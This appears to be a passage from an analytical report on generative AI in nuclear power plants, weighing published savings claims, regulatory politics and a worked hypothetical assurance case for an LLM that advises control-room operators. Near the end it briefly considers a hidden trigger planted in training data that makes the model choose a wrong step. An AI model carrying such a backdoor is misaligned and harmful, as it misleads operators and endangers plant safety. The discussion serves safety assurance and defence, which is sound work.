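Other published claims of savings have similar weaknesses. In Nuclear Engineering International's *Working smarter in nuclear*, Nuclearn's Bradley Fox says that one team halved the time it took to prepare procedures, but this is an anecdote from the seller. ScottMadden used interviews and past workloads to identify possible savings of "up to 400+ hours" and nearly $9 million for one operator. The two figures must measure different things, because otherwise each hour saved would be worth about $22,500.

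The industry can measure benefits when it has a suitable metric. ScottMadden finds the strongest evidence of lasting value in specialised tools, such as programs that optimise the arrangement of fuel in the core. Operators have used these across whole fleets for several fuel cycles and have published the fuel savings. Fuel consumption is much easier to compare than the quality of an engineer's search.

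### From search tool to adviser to default

Adelard warned ONR that people may come to use a model for tasks nobody has assured it for. For example, engineers can start using a search tool for advice without any change to the software or its approval. The tool becomes the default when their schedules assume they will use it and they no longer know how to find the answer without it.

There is good evidence that suppliers want to move from search to advice. Atomic Canyon is adding a troubleshooting tool to NIVA. Nuclearn grew from a single product to a range that includes tools for work planning and equipment diagnosis. Seed Daily (2025) reported that Gamma2 had solved the pump problem in Texas in under four hours, using 20 years of data. But a plant must choose to install a new product, which gives it a chance to ask for new evidence.

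There is less evidence that the use of AI tools expands without anyone making a new decision. Nuclearn's Jerrold Vincent said that users tell the company informally, "It makes me feel more confident that I haven't missed something." He meant this as praise, but it suggests that some people use a tool for finding and drafting to check for omissions, which are the errors that reviewers of AI output find hardest to notice.

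A change of settings could expand the software's role in sorting reports. At a plant that files 40 reports a day, staff read 20 if the software handles half of them and about five if it handles 87 per cent. Lowering the confidence threshold above which the software acts alone might be enough to produce that increase. ScottMadden already encourages plants to ask whether every condition report "still needs to reach" the screening committee. That proposal is at least open, so managers can debate it and regulators can question it.

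Research on automation bias makes it plausible that people check a tool's output less as they get used to it, but no study seems to have followed nuclear staff over months to see whether the questions they ask it change. Plants could find out from their own records of those questions.

### The case for using the tools

Operators have so far kept language models away from plant controls, where caution matters most, and Atomic Canyon's chief executive says machines should not make operating decisions. Nuclear companies have also been slow to trust earlier technology, so their rapid adoption of a search tool does not mean they will hurry to automate a reactor.

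The tools should also be compared with what people do without them. In July 2026 the NRC finalised a "white" finding, the second lowest of its four grades, against the V.C. Summer plant in South Carolina. Nuclear News reports that the plant had failed to plan and carry out maintenance properly on an emergency feedwater pump. The report does not connect the failure with AI. People who search paper records and older databases can also miss a document or use an outdated one, and plants seldom publish how often that happens.

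Human attention is limited as well. Analysts who inspect the lids of reactor vessels for cracks must examine what EPRI Journal (2025) calls "miles of data". Software for that job would be predictive rather than generative, but a language model could similarly help a tired engineer review a long list of old reports.

Refusing a useful tool can therefore make a plant less safe. Nuclearn argues that a backlog "is risk", and the argument is sound even though the company sells the remedy. Suppose a report of a fault in a standby pump normally waits ten days for someone to read it. With the software it waits one day, except that a share $m$ of such reports go to the wrong place and the fault stays hidden until a test 90 days later. The average delay is then

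$$(1-m)\times1+m\times90$$

days. This is shorter than ten days as long as the software misroutes fewer than about 10 per cent of serious reports. If staff already read every report within two days, the limit falls to about 1 per cent. The same software could thus make one plant safer and another less safe, and a licensee cannot tell which without measuring both its present delays and the software's misses.

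### The dispute over political pressure

Guerra and Khlaaf also argue that the US government is using an AI race as a pretext to weaken nuclear regulation. They object to a February 2025 order that gave the White House oversight of rules made by independent agencies, and to a licensing deadline that applies whether or not a design has a safety record. They also object to Executive Order 14300's attack on the principles that radiation risk rises in proportion to dose, with no completely safe level, and that plants must keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). AI Now Institute's *Power Companies Are Using AI To Build Nuclear Power Plants* describes both critics as proponents of nuclear power.

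The Energy Department does not appear to have answered their report directly. Its officials say that experts stay in charge. At the IAEA symposium, Rian Bahran said that AI would analyse how designs could fail "with minimal human intervention", then added, "But of course, with humans in the loop." The two statements are compatible only if a small amount of human attention is enough, and nobody has measured whether it is.

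Industry replies that the old system was wasteful. Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, said at the signing that companies were "answering silly questions, not the important ones". Stein, in *Understanding the NRC Independence Debate*, says the NRC was never wholly independent of the rest of government, but considers its independence from the nuclear industry essential. Yet Stein also records events that support the critics. In June 2025 the White House dismissed an NRC commissioner whose term ran to 2029, and an official from its cost-cutting team reportedly expected the agency to "rubberstamp" designs that the Energy Department had approved.

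A new NRC rule lets applicants reuse test data and analysis from Energy and Defense Department projects. After critics such as the Union of Concerned Scientists objected, the NRC added a passage saying that its safety standards had not changed, FedScoop reports. It also said that the rule did not allow it to skip an independent review.

The NRC's other new rules give some support to both sides. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that Part 53, the NRC's new framework for licensing reactors, does not use the term ALARA. The NRC says its general radiation standards are sufficient. But Part 53 relies more than the older rules on probabilistic risk assessment, which Guerra and Khlaaf count among the pillars of nuclear safety that they fear for. According to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026), a November 2026 rule fits contested hearings to the 18- and 12-month schedules.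 But the NRC withdrew proposals to restrict representation by non-lawyers and to require objectors to argue the merits of their case earlier.

A change to the NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards could matter more for AI. This committee of outside experts has reviewed reactor safety since the 1950s. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reports that a new rule will take effect in February 2027 unless significant objections arrive first. The rule would limit the committee to reviews that the NRC considers legally necessary and to "novel or noteworthy" issues. The committee's chairman supports the change. A language model in a protection system would surely be novel, but an existing plant would normally add one through a licence amendment. The rule drops the wording that lets the NRC refer amendments to the committee, though the commissioners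 could still choose to ask for a review.

Political pressure on the NRC is well documented. Its most worrying effect is probably the loss of senior staff, because judging an unfamiliar technology takes experience. None of this shows that the NRC has approved an unsafe reactor or accepted a safety argument because an AI system wrote it.

### Where the appetite exceeds the evidence

Wanting to use generative AI for document search is reasonable if engineers open the original document and can still search in other ways. The claimed savings are poorly supported, but a plant that overestimates them mostly wastes its own money. The same is true of using it to sort reports about office chairs and broken lamps.

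The published accuracy figure cannot justify letting a model sort reports about safety equipment without a person reading them, though plants may have good private data on this. Models can save time drafting text whose content engineers have already settled, but the evidence does not support using them to produce safety analysis that reviewers then approve.

The gap between deployment plans and evidence is widest for advice on faults, because suppliers are already selling it based on anecdotes such as the pump in Texas. Officials have larger ambitions for control, where there is even less evidence from plants, but no operator is acting on those ambitions with a generative model. An engineer could get advice tomorrow without the operator taking any such step, by asking a search tool whether a noisy pump is safe to run.

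## What a sufficient assurance case would contain

A plant that wanted its operators to take advice from a language model would need an assurance case for that use, and no such case appears to have been published. The closest exercise was in Britain, where regulators and four nuclear companies worked through two possible uses of AI. ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026) found no fundamental reason why either would be incompatible with the existing rules, but both used supervised learning to interpret images, and ONR does not treat the findings as a formal regulatory position. When ONR (2026) announced the results, it said the project had demonstrated that industry can safely pursue a wider range of AI uses under the present rules, but discussions of two image-recognition systems cannot establish that for language models.

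This hypothetical example shows what the work would involve for an LLM that explains alarms to control-room operators at a pressurised water reactor and suggests the next step of the procedure. The example's figures are assumptions chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

Safety engineers often set out such a case in claims-argument-evidence notation. A claim is a statement that could be false, evidence is something others can check, and the argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. For this alarm assistant, the top claim might be that using it at steady power does not add unacceptably to the risk of an accident. Four narrower claims would support it:

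- The licensee has found the ways in which an answer could contribute to an accident.
- Operators will rarely follow a dangerous answer.
- If they do follow one, the protection system still works.
- These claims will stay true when the model, the documents or the plant change.

The notation makes gaps visible, but it can't show whether the evidence is good. The licensee also has to show that the assistant is worth having. Adelard points out that a random number generator could be safe if its outputs were tightly bounded, so safety alone does not justify using AI.

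### The use and its limits

The licensee starts by writing down what the assistant may do. In the example, it runs on the plant's own computers and receives measurements through a one-way link. It works only while the reactor is at steady power, and its screen goes blank when the reactor trips. It may suggest only steps from the current alarm procedures. If it has no answer within 20 seconds, it displays "no answer". Operators cannot type questions to it.

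The ban on questions removes much of what people like about chatbots. But it means every input comes from the alarm system, so engineers can list the inputs and count how often each occurs. They can also enforce the limits with conventional software, because reactor power and trip status are simple measurements.

SACE, a method from the University of York for assuring autonomous systems in complex environments, is useful at this stage. Developers using it define the operating context and then show what happens when the system leaves it. The alarm assistant would leave its context if, for example, a trip occurred while the model was still writing. York wrote SACE for systems such as vehicles and robots, and there seems to be no published use of it for a generative model in service.

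### How an answer could contribute to an accident

Suppose an alarm warns that the water in a steam generator is low, and the cause is a feedwater valve that has started to close.

A wrong answer might attribute the low level reading to a faulty sensor and suggest switching the feedwater to manual control. If the operator does so and waits, the level falls until the reactor trips and the plant needs auxiliary feedwater. A late answer could have the same result if the crew waits for it before opening the procedure. An incomplete answer might explain the low level but omit a second alarm, which shows that one of the auxiliary pumps is out of service. The crew would not know that a trip would be more dangerous than usual.

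A persuasive but wrong answer can mislead a crew that has already understood the problem. An operator who correctly suspects a faulty valve may drop the idea after reading a fluent account of sensor failure. Ordinary hazard analysis of control-room displays could easily overlook this, because gauges show readings without explanations. Adelard recommends examining the whole system from several viewpoints, including the operators' tasks, and using prompt words such as "more", "less" and "other" to find what might go wrong. It also says that prompt words for faults peculiar to AI still need to be developed.

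The analysis should change the design. For example, the operator could record a diagnosis before the assistant shows its own. Adelard describes a stricter version, in which the assistant alerts the operator only when the two diagnoses disagree. This would better protect a correct first diagnosis, though operators might become careless if they expected the assistant to catch their mistakes.

### A safety class and an error rate

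Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) rates advisory systems as low risk on its scale of autonomy, but warns that one could still pose a high risk if it misled operators about critical decisions. The document also has a separate scale that accounts for how easily people or monitors can detect a failure. It rates a hard-to-detect failure as a medium risk if the effect on safety functions is minor, and as a high risk if the effect is significant. This second scale suits the alarm assistant better because the assistant's most worrying errors are plausible, and therefore hard to detect.

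A British licensee might propose class 3, the lowest, arguing that the assistant plays no part after a trip. An American licensee would probably call it not safety-related. Either would have to reconsider the classification if operators started using the assistant in emergency procedures.

The error rate has to fit the class. Suppose operators use the assistant for 2,000 alarms a year, follow half of its dangerous answers, and cause a trip every time they do. The licensee decides to accept no more than 0.1 extra trips a year. If $p$ is the share of answers that are dangerous, then

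$$2{,}000\times p\times 0.5\le 0.1$$

so $p$ can be no higher than 1 in 10,000. That is the best figure ONR normally accepts for any computer system. For class 3 it normally accepts nothing better than 1 in 100, so the first design fails on paper, before anyone has tested the model.

A checker of the kind used to bound a controller can close the gap. In the example, conventional software compares each suggested step with the state of the plant. It blocks the step for a faulty level sensor unless that sensor disagrees with the other three. If the checker misses no more than one dangerous answer in 100, the model can give a dangerous answer once in 100 alarms and the plant still meets its target:

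$$2{,}000\times\frac{1}{100}\times\frac{1}{100}\times 0.5=0.1$$

The licensee now needs about 300 failure-free tests of the model instead of 30,000. But this reduces the total testing only if engineers can justify the checker partly by analysis. To show the checker's miss rate by testing alone, they would need about 300 dangerous answers from the model, and the checker would have to block them all. If the model gives one dangerous answer per 100 alarms, producing that many would take about 30,000 alarms.

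Engineers can analyse the checker because the procedures contain a finite number of steps. If there are 600 alarms with eight steps each, engineers have to write and review conditions for 4,800 steps. These conditions only need to exclude clearly unacceptable steps, not identify the best one.

### Evidence on the parts

The licensee then needs a way to tell whether it has collected the right kinds of evidence. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation (GAINE)* (Boring, Spielman and colleagues, 2026) provides a grid for this, which divides an LLM's life into data, development, deployment and monitoring phases. In each phase, evaluators assess whether the developers built the system correctly, whether it works as intended, and how it compares with alternatives. Each assessment has an automated and a human form, which makes 24 kinds of evaluation.

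Idaho National Laboratory has tried GAINE on MIRACLE, a family of small language models that find and summarise NRC documents. Boring and colleagues describe evaluations that fall into six of the grid's 24 boxes, none in the monitoring phase. They found that a model can do well on automated measures and still have shortcomings when people use it, but they give no scores. The grid lists families of methods but does not specify metrics or pass marks, so it would help a licensee notice a missing test but not decide whether a result was good enough.

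AMLAS, another York method, covers the machine-learning component in more detail. It covers the stages from safety requirements through data, training and verification to deployment, with an argument and evidence for each. It assumes supervised learning, in which the developer chooses examples for a known task. Most of a general LLM's training took place before anyone had thought of the alarm assistant, so the licensee could apply AMLAS to its test data and any further training it did, but hardly to the original training. There also seems to be no published use of AMLAS for a generative model in service.

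**Data.** Adelard asks for data that are relevant, trustworthy and sufficient. For the alarm assistant, this means tests based on the plant's own alarms, with the correct steps agreed by people who did not build the assistant. Most alarms in the plant's records will be routine, so testers would have to add rare combinations from the simulator and weight the results to account for the additions.

Engineers fix the model's weights, its standing instructions and the software, remove deliberate randomness, and confirm that repeated inputs give identical answers. They report dangerous errors separately for each type of alarm.

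**Retrieval.** Every alarm has an identification number, so a conventional program can look up its procedure and check that the revision is current. Searching by similarity of meaning would add a source of error for no benefit. The model might still misread the right page, so the model tests would have to cover that error.

**Interface.** The screen shows the procedure beside the assistant's suggestion and labels the suggestion as AI-generated. It shows no confidence percentage, because Adelard found little evidence that such figures match the probability of being right. The original alarm display stays in view so that operators can see anything the assistant has left out.

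### Trials with operators

The estimate that operators follow half of the dangerous answers was an assumption, and only trials with operators can measure the actual fraction. Licensed crews would work through simulated alarms in three conditions: without help, with a program that only opens the right procedure, and with the alarm assistant. The second condition matters because the simpler program might provide most of the benefit.

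In some of the runs with the assistant, the experimenters would plant wrong, late and incomplete answers. The wrong answers should all be ones the checker would let through, because those are the errors operators would see in service, and they are probably harder to spot than average.

Suppose the experimenters plant 100 errors and the crews catch 80. The true share of errors that crews follow could then be as high as 29 per cent, still well below one half. With one planted error in every 20 answers and ten alarms an hour, the experiment takes 200 hours on the simulator. A single plant might struggle to spare that much time from training, but several plants with similar control rooms could share the work.

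The safety margin is less secure than it looks because people are worse at finding rare errors than common ones. At the claimed rates, an error passes the checker once in 10,000 answers, or once in five years of use. Crews who caught 80 per cent of errors in the trial might therefore catch far fewer in service. The licensee could plant a few errors in each year's simulator training to see whether the crews were catching fewer of them over time.

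### Shadow operation

In shadow operation, the assistant runs on live plant data for a year while operators cannot see its answers. Engineers compare each suggestion with what the crew did. At 2,000 alarms a year, up to 12 dangerous answers would still support the claim, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 answers are dangerous, if the answers were independent.

The crew's action is a useful comparison but not always right, so a panel would have to review every disagreement between the crew and the model. It would also have to review a random sample of agreements, in case both had made the same mistake. If they disagreed on 5 per cent of alarms, the panel would review about 100 disagreements in the year.

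A year of live data also shows how well the simulator represents the plant. It might reveal conditions the test designers had not thought of, such as alarms that arrive in bursts during maintenance or sensors that drop out for a few seconds. But shadow operation can't replace the simulator trials. The year will probably include few serious faults, and because nobody sees the answers, it provides no information about automation bias.

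No nuclear operator appears to have published results from shadow operation of a generative model in a control room. Existing plants could run such a trial now without adding much risk, as long as data can flow only from the plant to the model and the work does not distract the crew.

After a successful year, the plant would still introduce the assistant gradually. ONR says that extra protective measures may be appropriate while people learn about the risks of a new AI system. For the first six months, for example, a second operator could check each suggestion against the procedure before anyone acted on it.

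### Stop conditions

The licensee should decide in advance which results would make it switch the assistant off. Otherwise managers will have to decide after an error, when they have already spent the money and the crew is used to the tool.

At the claimed rates, the checker should block about 20 dangerous answers a year. It would block 30 or more in about 2 per cent of years, so the licensee could treat 30 as a sign that the model is worse than claimed. Two dangerous answers passing the checker in one year would be about as unlikely, and the licensee should then withdraw the assistant. After even one, the licensee should at least stop the assistant from answering that type of alarm until engineers understand the cause.

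Some conditions for turning off the assistant do not depend on statistics. It should shut down if a file's digital fingerprint has changed or if its procedure store does not match the plant's document-control records. The shift supervisor should also be able to turn it off at any time without giving a reason. This is practical only if the crews can manage without the assistant, so they would have to practise regularly with it turned off.

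### Doubts that could defeat the argument

Bloomfield and the computer scientist John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method that makes the search for objections part of the case. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) calls for mostly deductive arguments, in which the supporting claims, if true, guarantee the claim above them. Developers also record the objections they have found, called defeaters, and how they answered each one. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024) recommends writing a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe, to guard against confirmation bias.

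*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) distinguishes two kinds of defeater. A rebutting defeater is a reason to believe that the claim is false. If the assistant repeatedly confuses two pumps with similar names during testing, the developers can't resolve the problem by argument and have to correct the fault and test again. An undercutting defeater is only a reason to doubt the claim. For example, the simulator's alarms may not resemble real ones, which the licensee could address with data from shadow operation.

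The alarm assistant's model, its checker and the operator might all rely on the same wrong reading, and then the three factors in the calculation would no longer be independent. Giving the checker readings from other channels would solve this if a single sensor failed, but not if all four channels shared a calibration error. For that, the licensee would have to rely on the plant's existing defences against such errors.

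The model's training data may also have contained a hidden trigger that makes the model choose a wrong step in rare circumstances. Restricting the assistant to approved steps limits the harm, and the ban on typed questions makes a trigger harder to use. Neither measure rules out a trigger, so somebody with authority has to accept or reject the remaining doubt.

Residual doubts are the weakest part of the method, because authors can use them to set aside problems they have not solved. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to part of an illustrative case about the misuse of advanced models for cyber attacks. One claim is that monitoring detects all novel attacks within a day. The paper assumes, for the sake of the exercise, that the remaining doubt about this claim is minor, and the method then lets the assessor ignore it when weighing the evidence.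 The paper also notes that users of the method must set such thresholds themselves. This is the closest published application to generative models, but it does not concern a system in service.

For the alarm assistant, the licensee could decide before testing that a doubt is "minor" if, even when justified, it could not raise the number of extra trips above 0.1 a year. The possibility of a hidden trigger would not count as minor, because nobody can say how often the trigger might act. The licensee would need another reason to accept that doubt, such as the protection system's independence from the model.

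### What happens when something changes

The evidence applies to one exact combination of weights, instructions, settings, software and documents. Adelard expects any retraining to require complete revalidation.

Boring and colleagues are more lenient, suggesting that an established LLM with a slight refinement may need only a limited set of evaluations to confirm that it has not got worse. That is reasonable for a search tool, because engineers can still open the original document if the tool gets slightly worse. For the alarm assistant, a limited test could easily miss a new error on one type of alarm, so the licensee should repeat all the model tests. It can automate most of them, because the correct steps are already on file.

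| Change | Evidence to renew | Evidence that may still stand |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | All model tests, operator trials, and shadow operation | Hazard analysis; checker analysis, if its rules do not depend on the model |
| Standing instructions or sampling settings | All model tests; operator trials if the style of the answers changes | Checker analysis |
| Software or processor that runs the model | Repeatability, timing, and a comparison of all stored answers | Operator trials, if the answers are identical |
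| One revised alarm procedure | Checker rules and model tests for every alarm that uses it | Tests for other alarms, if the model never sees that procedure |
| New search method or document index | Retrieval tests and all model tests | Checker analysis |
| Screen layout or operator training | Operator trials | Model and checker tests |
| Plant modification, or a change in the pattern of alarms | Hazard analysis, test data and error rates; shadow operation if the change is large | Tests for alarms that the change does not affect |

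The row for a revised procedure shows how much the work of keeping a case up to date depends on the tool's design. The alarm assistant looks up each procedure by number, so a new revision affects only the alarms that use it. In a tool that searches by meaning, a new document can displace an old one in the results for a question on another subject, so there is no clear limit to which answers a change could affect.

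Supplier updates are a bigger problem. Reactors run for decades, while commercial suppliers often retire a model within a few years. A plant that runs the model on a vendor's server would need a contract that fixes the version, guarantees notice of any change, and keeps the old version available while the plant tests the new one. Keeping the model's weights on site avoids forced updates, but the surrounding software will still need security fixes. For each fix, the plant must either keep running software with a known weakness or install the fix and renew some of its assurance evidence.

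Drift in the mix of alarms can undermine the case even if nobody changes the assistant. Suppose 2 per cent of alarms are of a difficult type, for which 20 per cent of the assistant's answers are dangerous, compared with 0.5 per cent for the rest. Overall, about 1 answer in 112 is dangerous, which meets the target. If an ageing sensor raises the share of difficult alarms to 6 per cent, the rate rises to about 1 in 60. Fingerprint checks would not detect this because the model has not changed. To catch the change, the plant has to compare the mix of alarms with the mix in its tests, perhaps every month.

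### The American test for unapproved changes

In the United States, the regulation 10 CFR 50.59 determines whether a licensee can make a change without the NRC's prior approval. It covers changes to the plant or procedures as the safety analysis report describes them, along with some tests and experiments. The licensee must request a licence amendment if the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of eight criteria. The criteria include a more than minimal increase in the frequency of an accident or in the likelihood that important equipment will malfunction, and the possibility of a new type of accident. The licensee must show that the change is safe whether or not it needs the NRC's approval.

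Licensees first screen out changes that could not adversely affect the functions described in the safety report. A document search tool would normally be screened out. The alarm assistant might be too, since it controls nothing, but this is debatable because it affects operators. If the safety report assumes operators will respond correctly to an alarm, software that could mislead them should get a full evaluation.

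That evaluation would be difficult. NRC guidance from 2018 lets licensees argue qualitatively that a digital modification is sufficiently unlikely to fail, based on its design features, the quality of the design process and operating experience. For a language model, all three kinds of evidence are weak. The checker is conventional software and would be much easier to defend, so the licensee would do best to base the argument on it.

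Small updates can also add up. If the licensee compares each version of the assistant only with the one before, it could judge ten changes in a row to be minimal even though the tenth version is much worse than the original. The licensee should therefore compare every version with the one in the approved case. British licensees face a similar question because their licences require them to grade each modification by its importance to safety.

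### Evidence for other uses

Most of these steps apply to any use of a generative model, but the amount of evidence varies enormously.

| Use | Evidence needed | Available now | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document search | How often answers omit, misquote or use superseded documents, and how often staff notice | Small tests, mostly of older models; vendors' claims | Error rates from plants that use the tools |
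| Advice to operators | Rate of dangerous answers, a justified checker, crew trials with planted errors, shadow operation | Training simulators; demonstrations; automation-bias studies in other fields | Measurements with licensed crews; an agreed set of alarm tests |
| Control outside the protection system | How often it would cause a trip; a verified checker and fallback; separate sensors | Bounding designs; simulated rod control | Tests with faults and long sequences of commands; a benefit over conventional control |
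| Protection function | A complete specification; failure in no more than 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands; independent examination; a diverse backup | For an LLM, almost nothing; for small networks, some proofs | A way to link weights to requirements; a credible basis for such a low failure rate |

A plant could assemble an assurance case for document search within months, mostly from records it already has. A case for the alarm assistant would probably take several years, but all the methods exist. Non-safety control needs similar evidence, and engineers can bound a valve command more tightly than a piece of advice. The main difficulty with non-safety control is justifying the use of a language model at all.

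For a protection function, the licensee would need analytical methods that nobody has yet developed for large models, however much money and time it had. Adelard recommends that Britain develop and try out assurance techniques for AI used for information, advice and limited control before attempting full autonomy. It considers the nuclear industry to be still in the early stages of the first phase of Adelard's route map.

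### Who would produce the evidence

The licensee would have to write the hazard analysis and the limits itself, because it knows the plant and is responsible for it. The tool's vendor would supply evidence on the checker, the retrieval and the standing instructions. An industry body such as EPRI could run the operator trials for several plants at once, and the results would be more credible if the vendor did not choose the scenarios.

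Adelard says that a licensee using a pre-trained model should have enough detail about the training data to show that the data is relevant to the application. Only the model's developer can describe the original training, and many decline to. A few developers publish their training data, including the Allen Institute for AI for its OLMo models. A licensee could also ask a supplier to let an independent assessor inspect the data in confidence.

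Disclosing the training data would let an assessor check whether it included the test questions and look for known signs of tampering. The benefit would be limited, because nobody can review trillions of words and disclosure would not explain why the model chose a particular step for a particular alarm.

If the supplier refuses to disclose the training data, the licensee can still make a case for document search, using tests on the plant's own questions and a rule that staff open the original document. For the alarm assistant, the licensee could rely on the checker and the protection system, but some doubt about the training data would remain, and the regulator might not accept it. For a protection function, the licensee could not complete even the first half of the British demonstration, which concerns how the supplier made the system.
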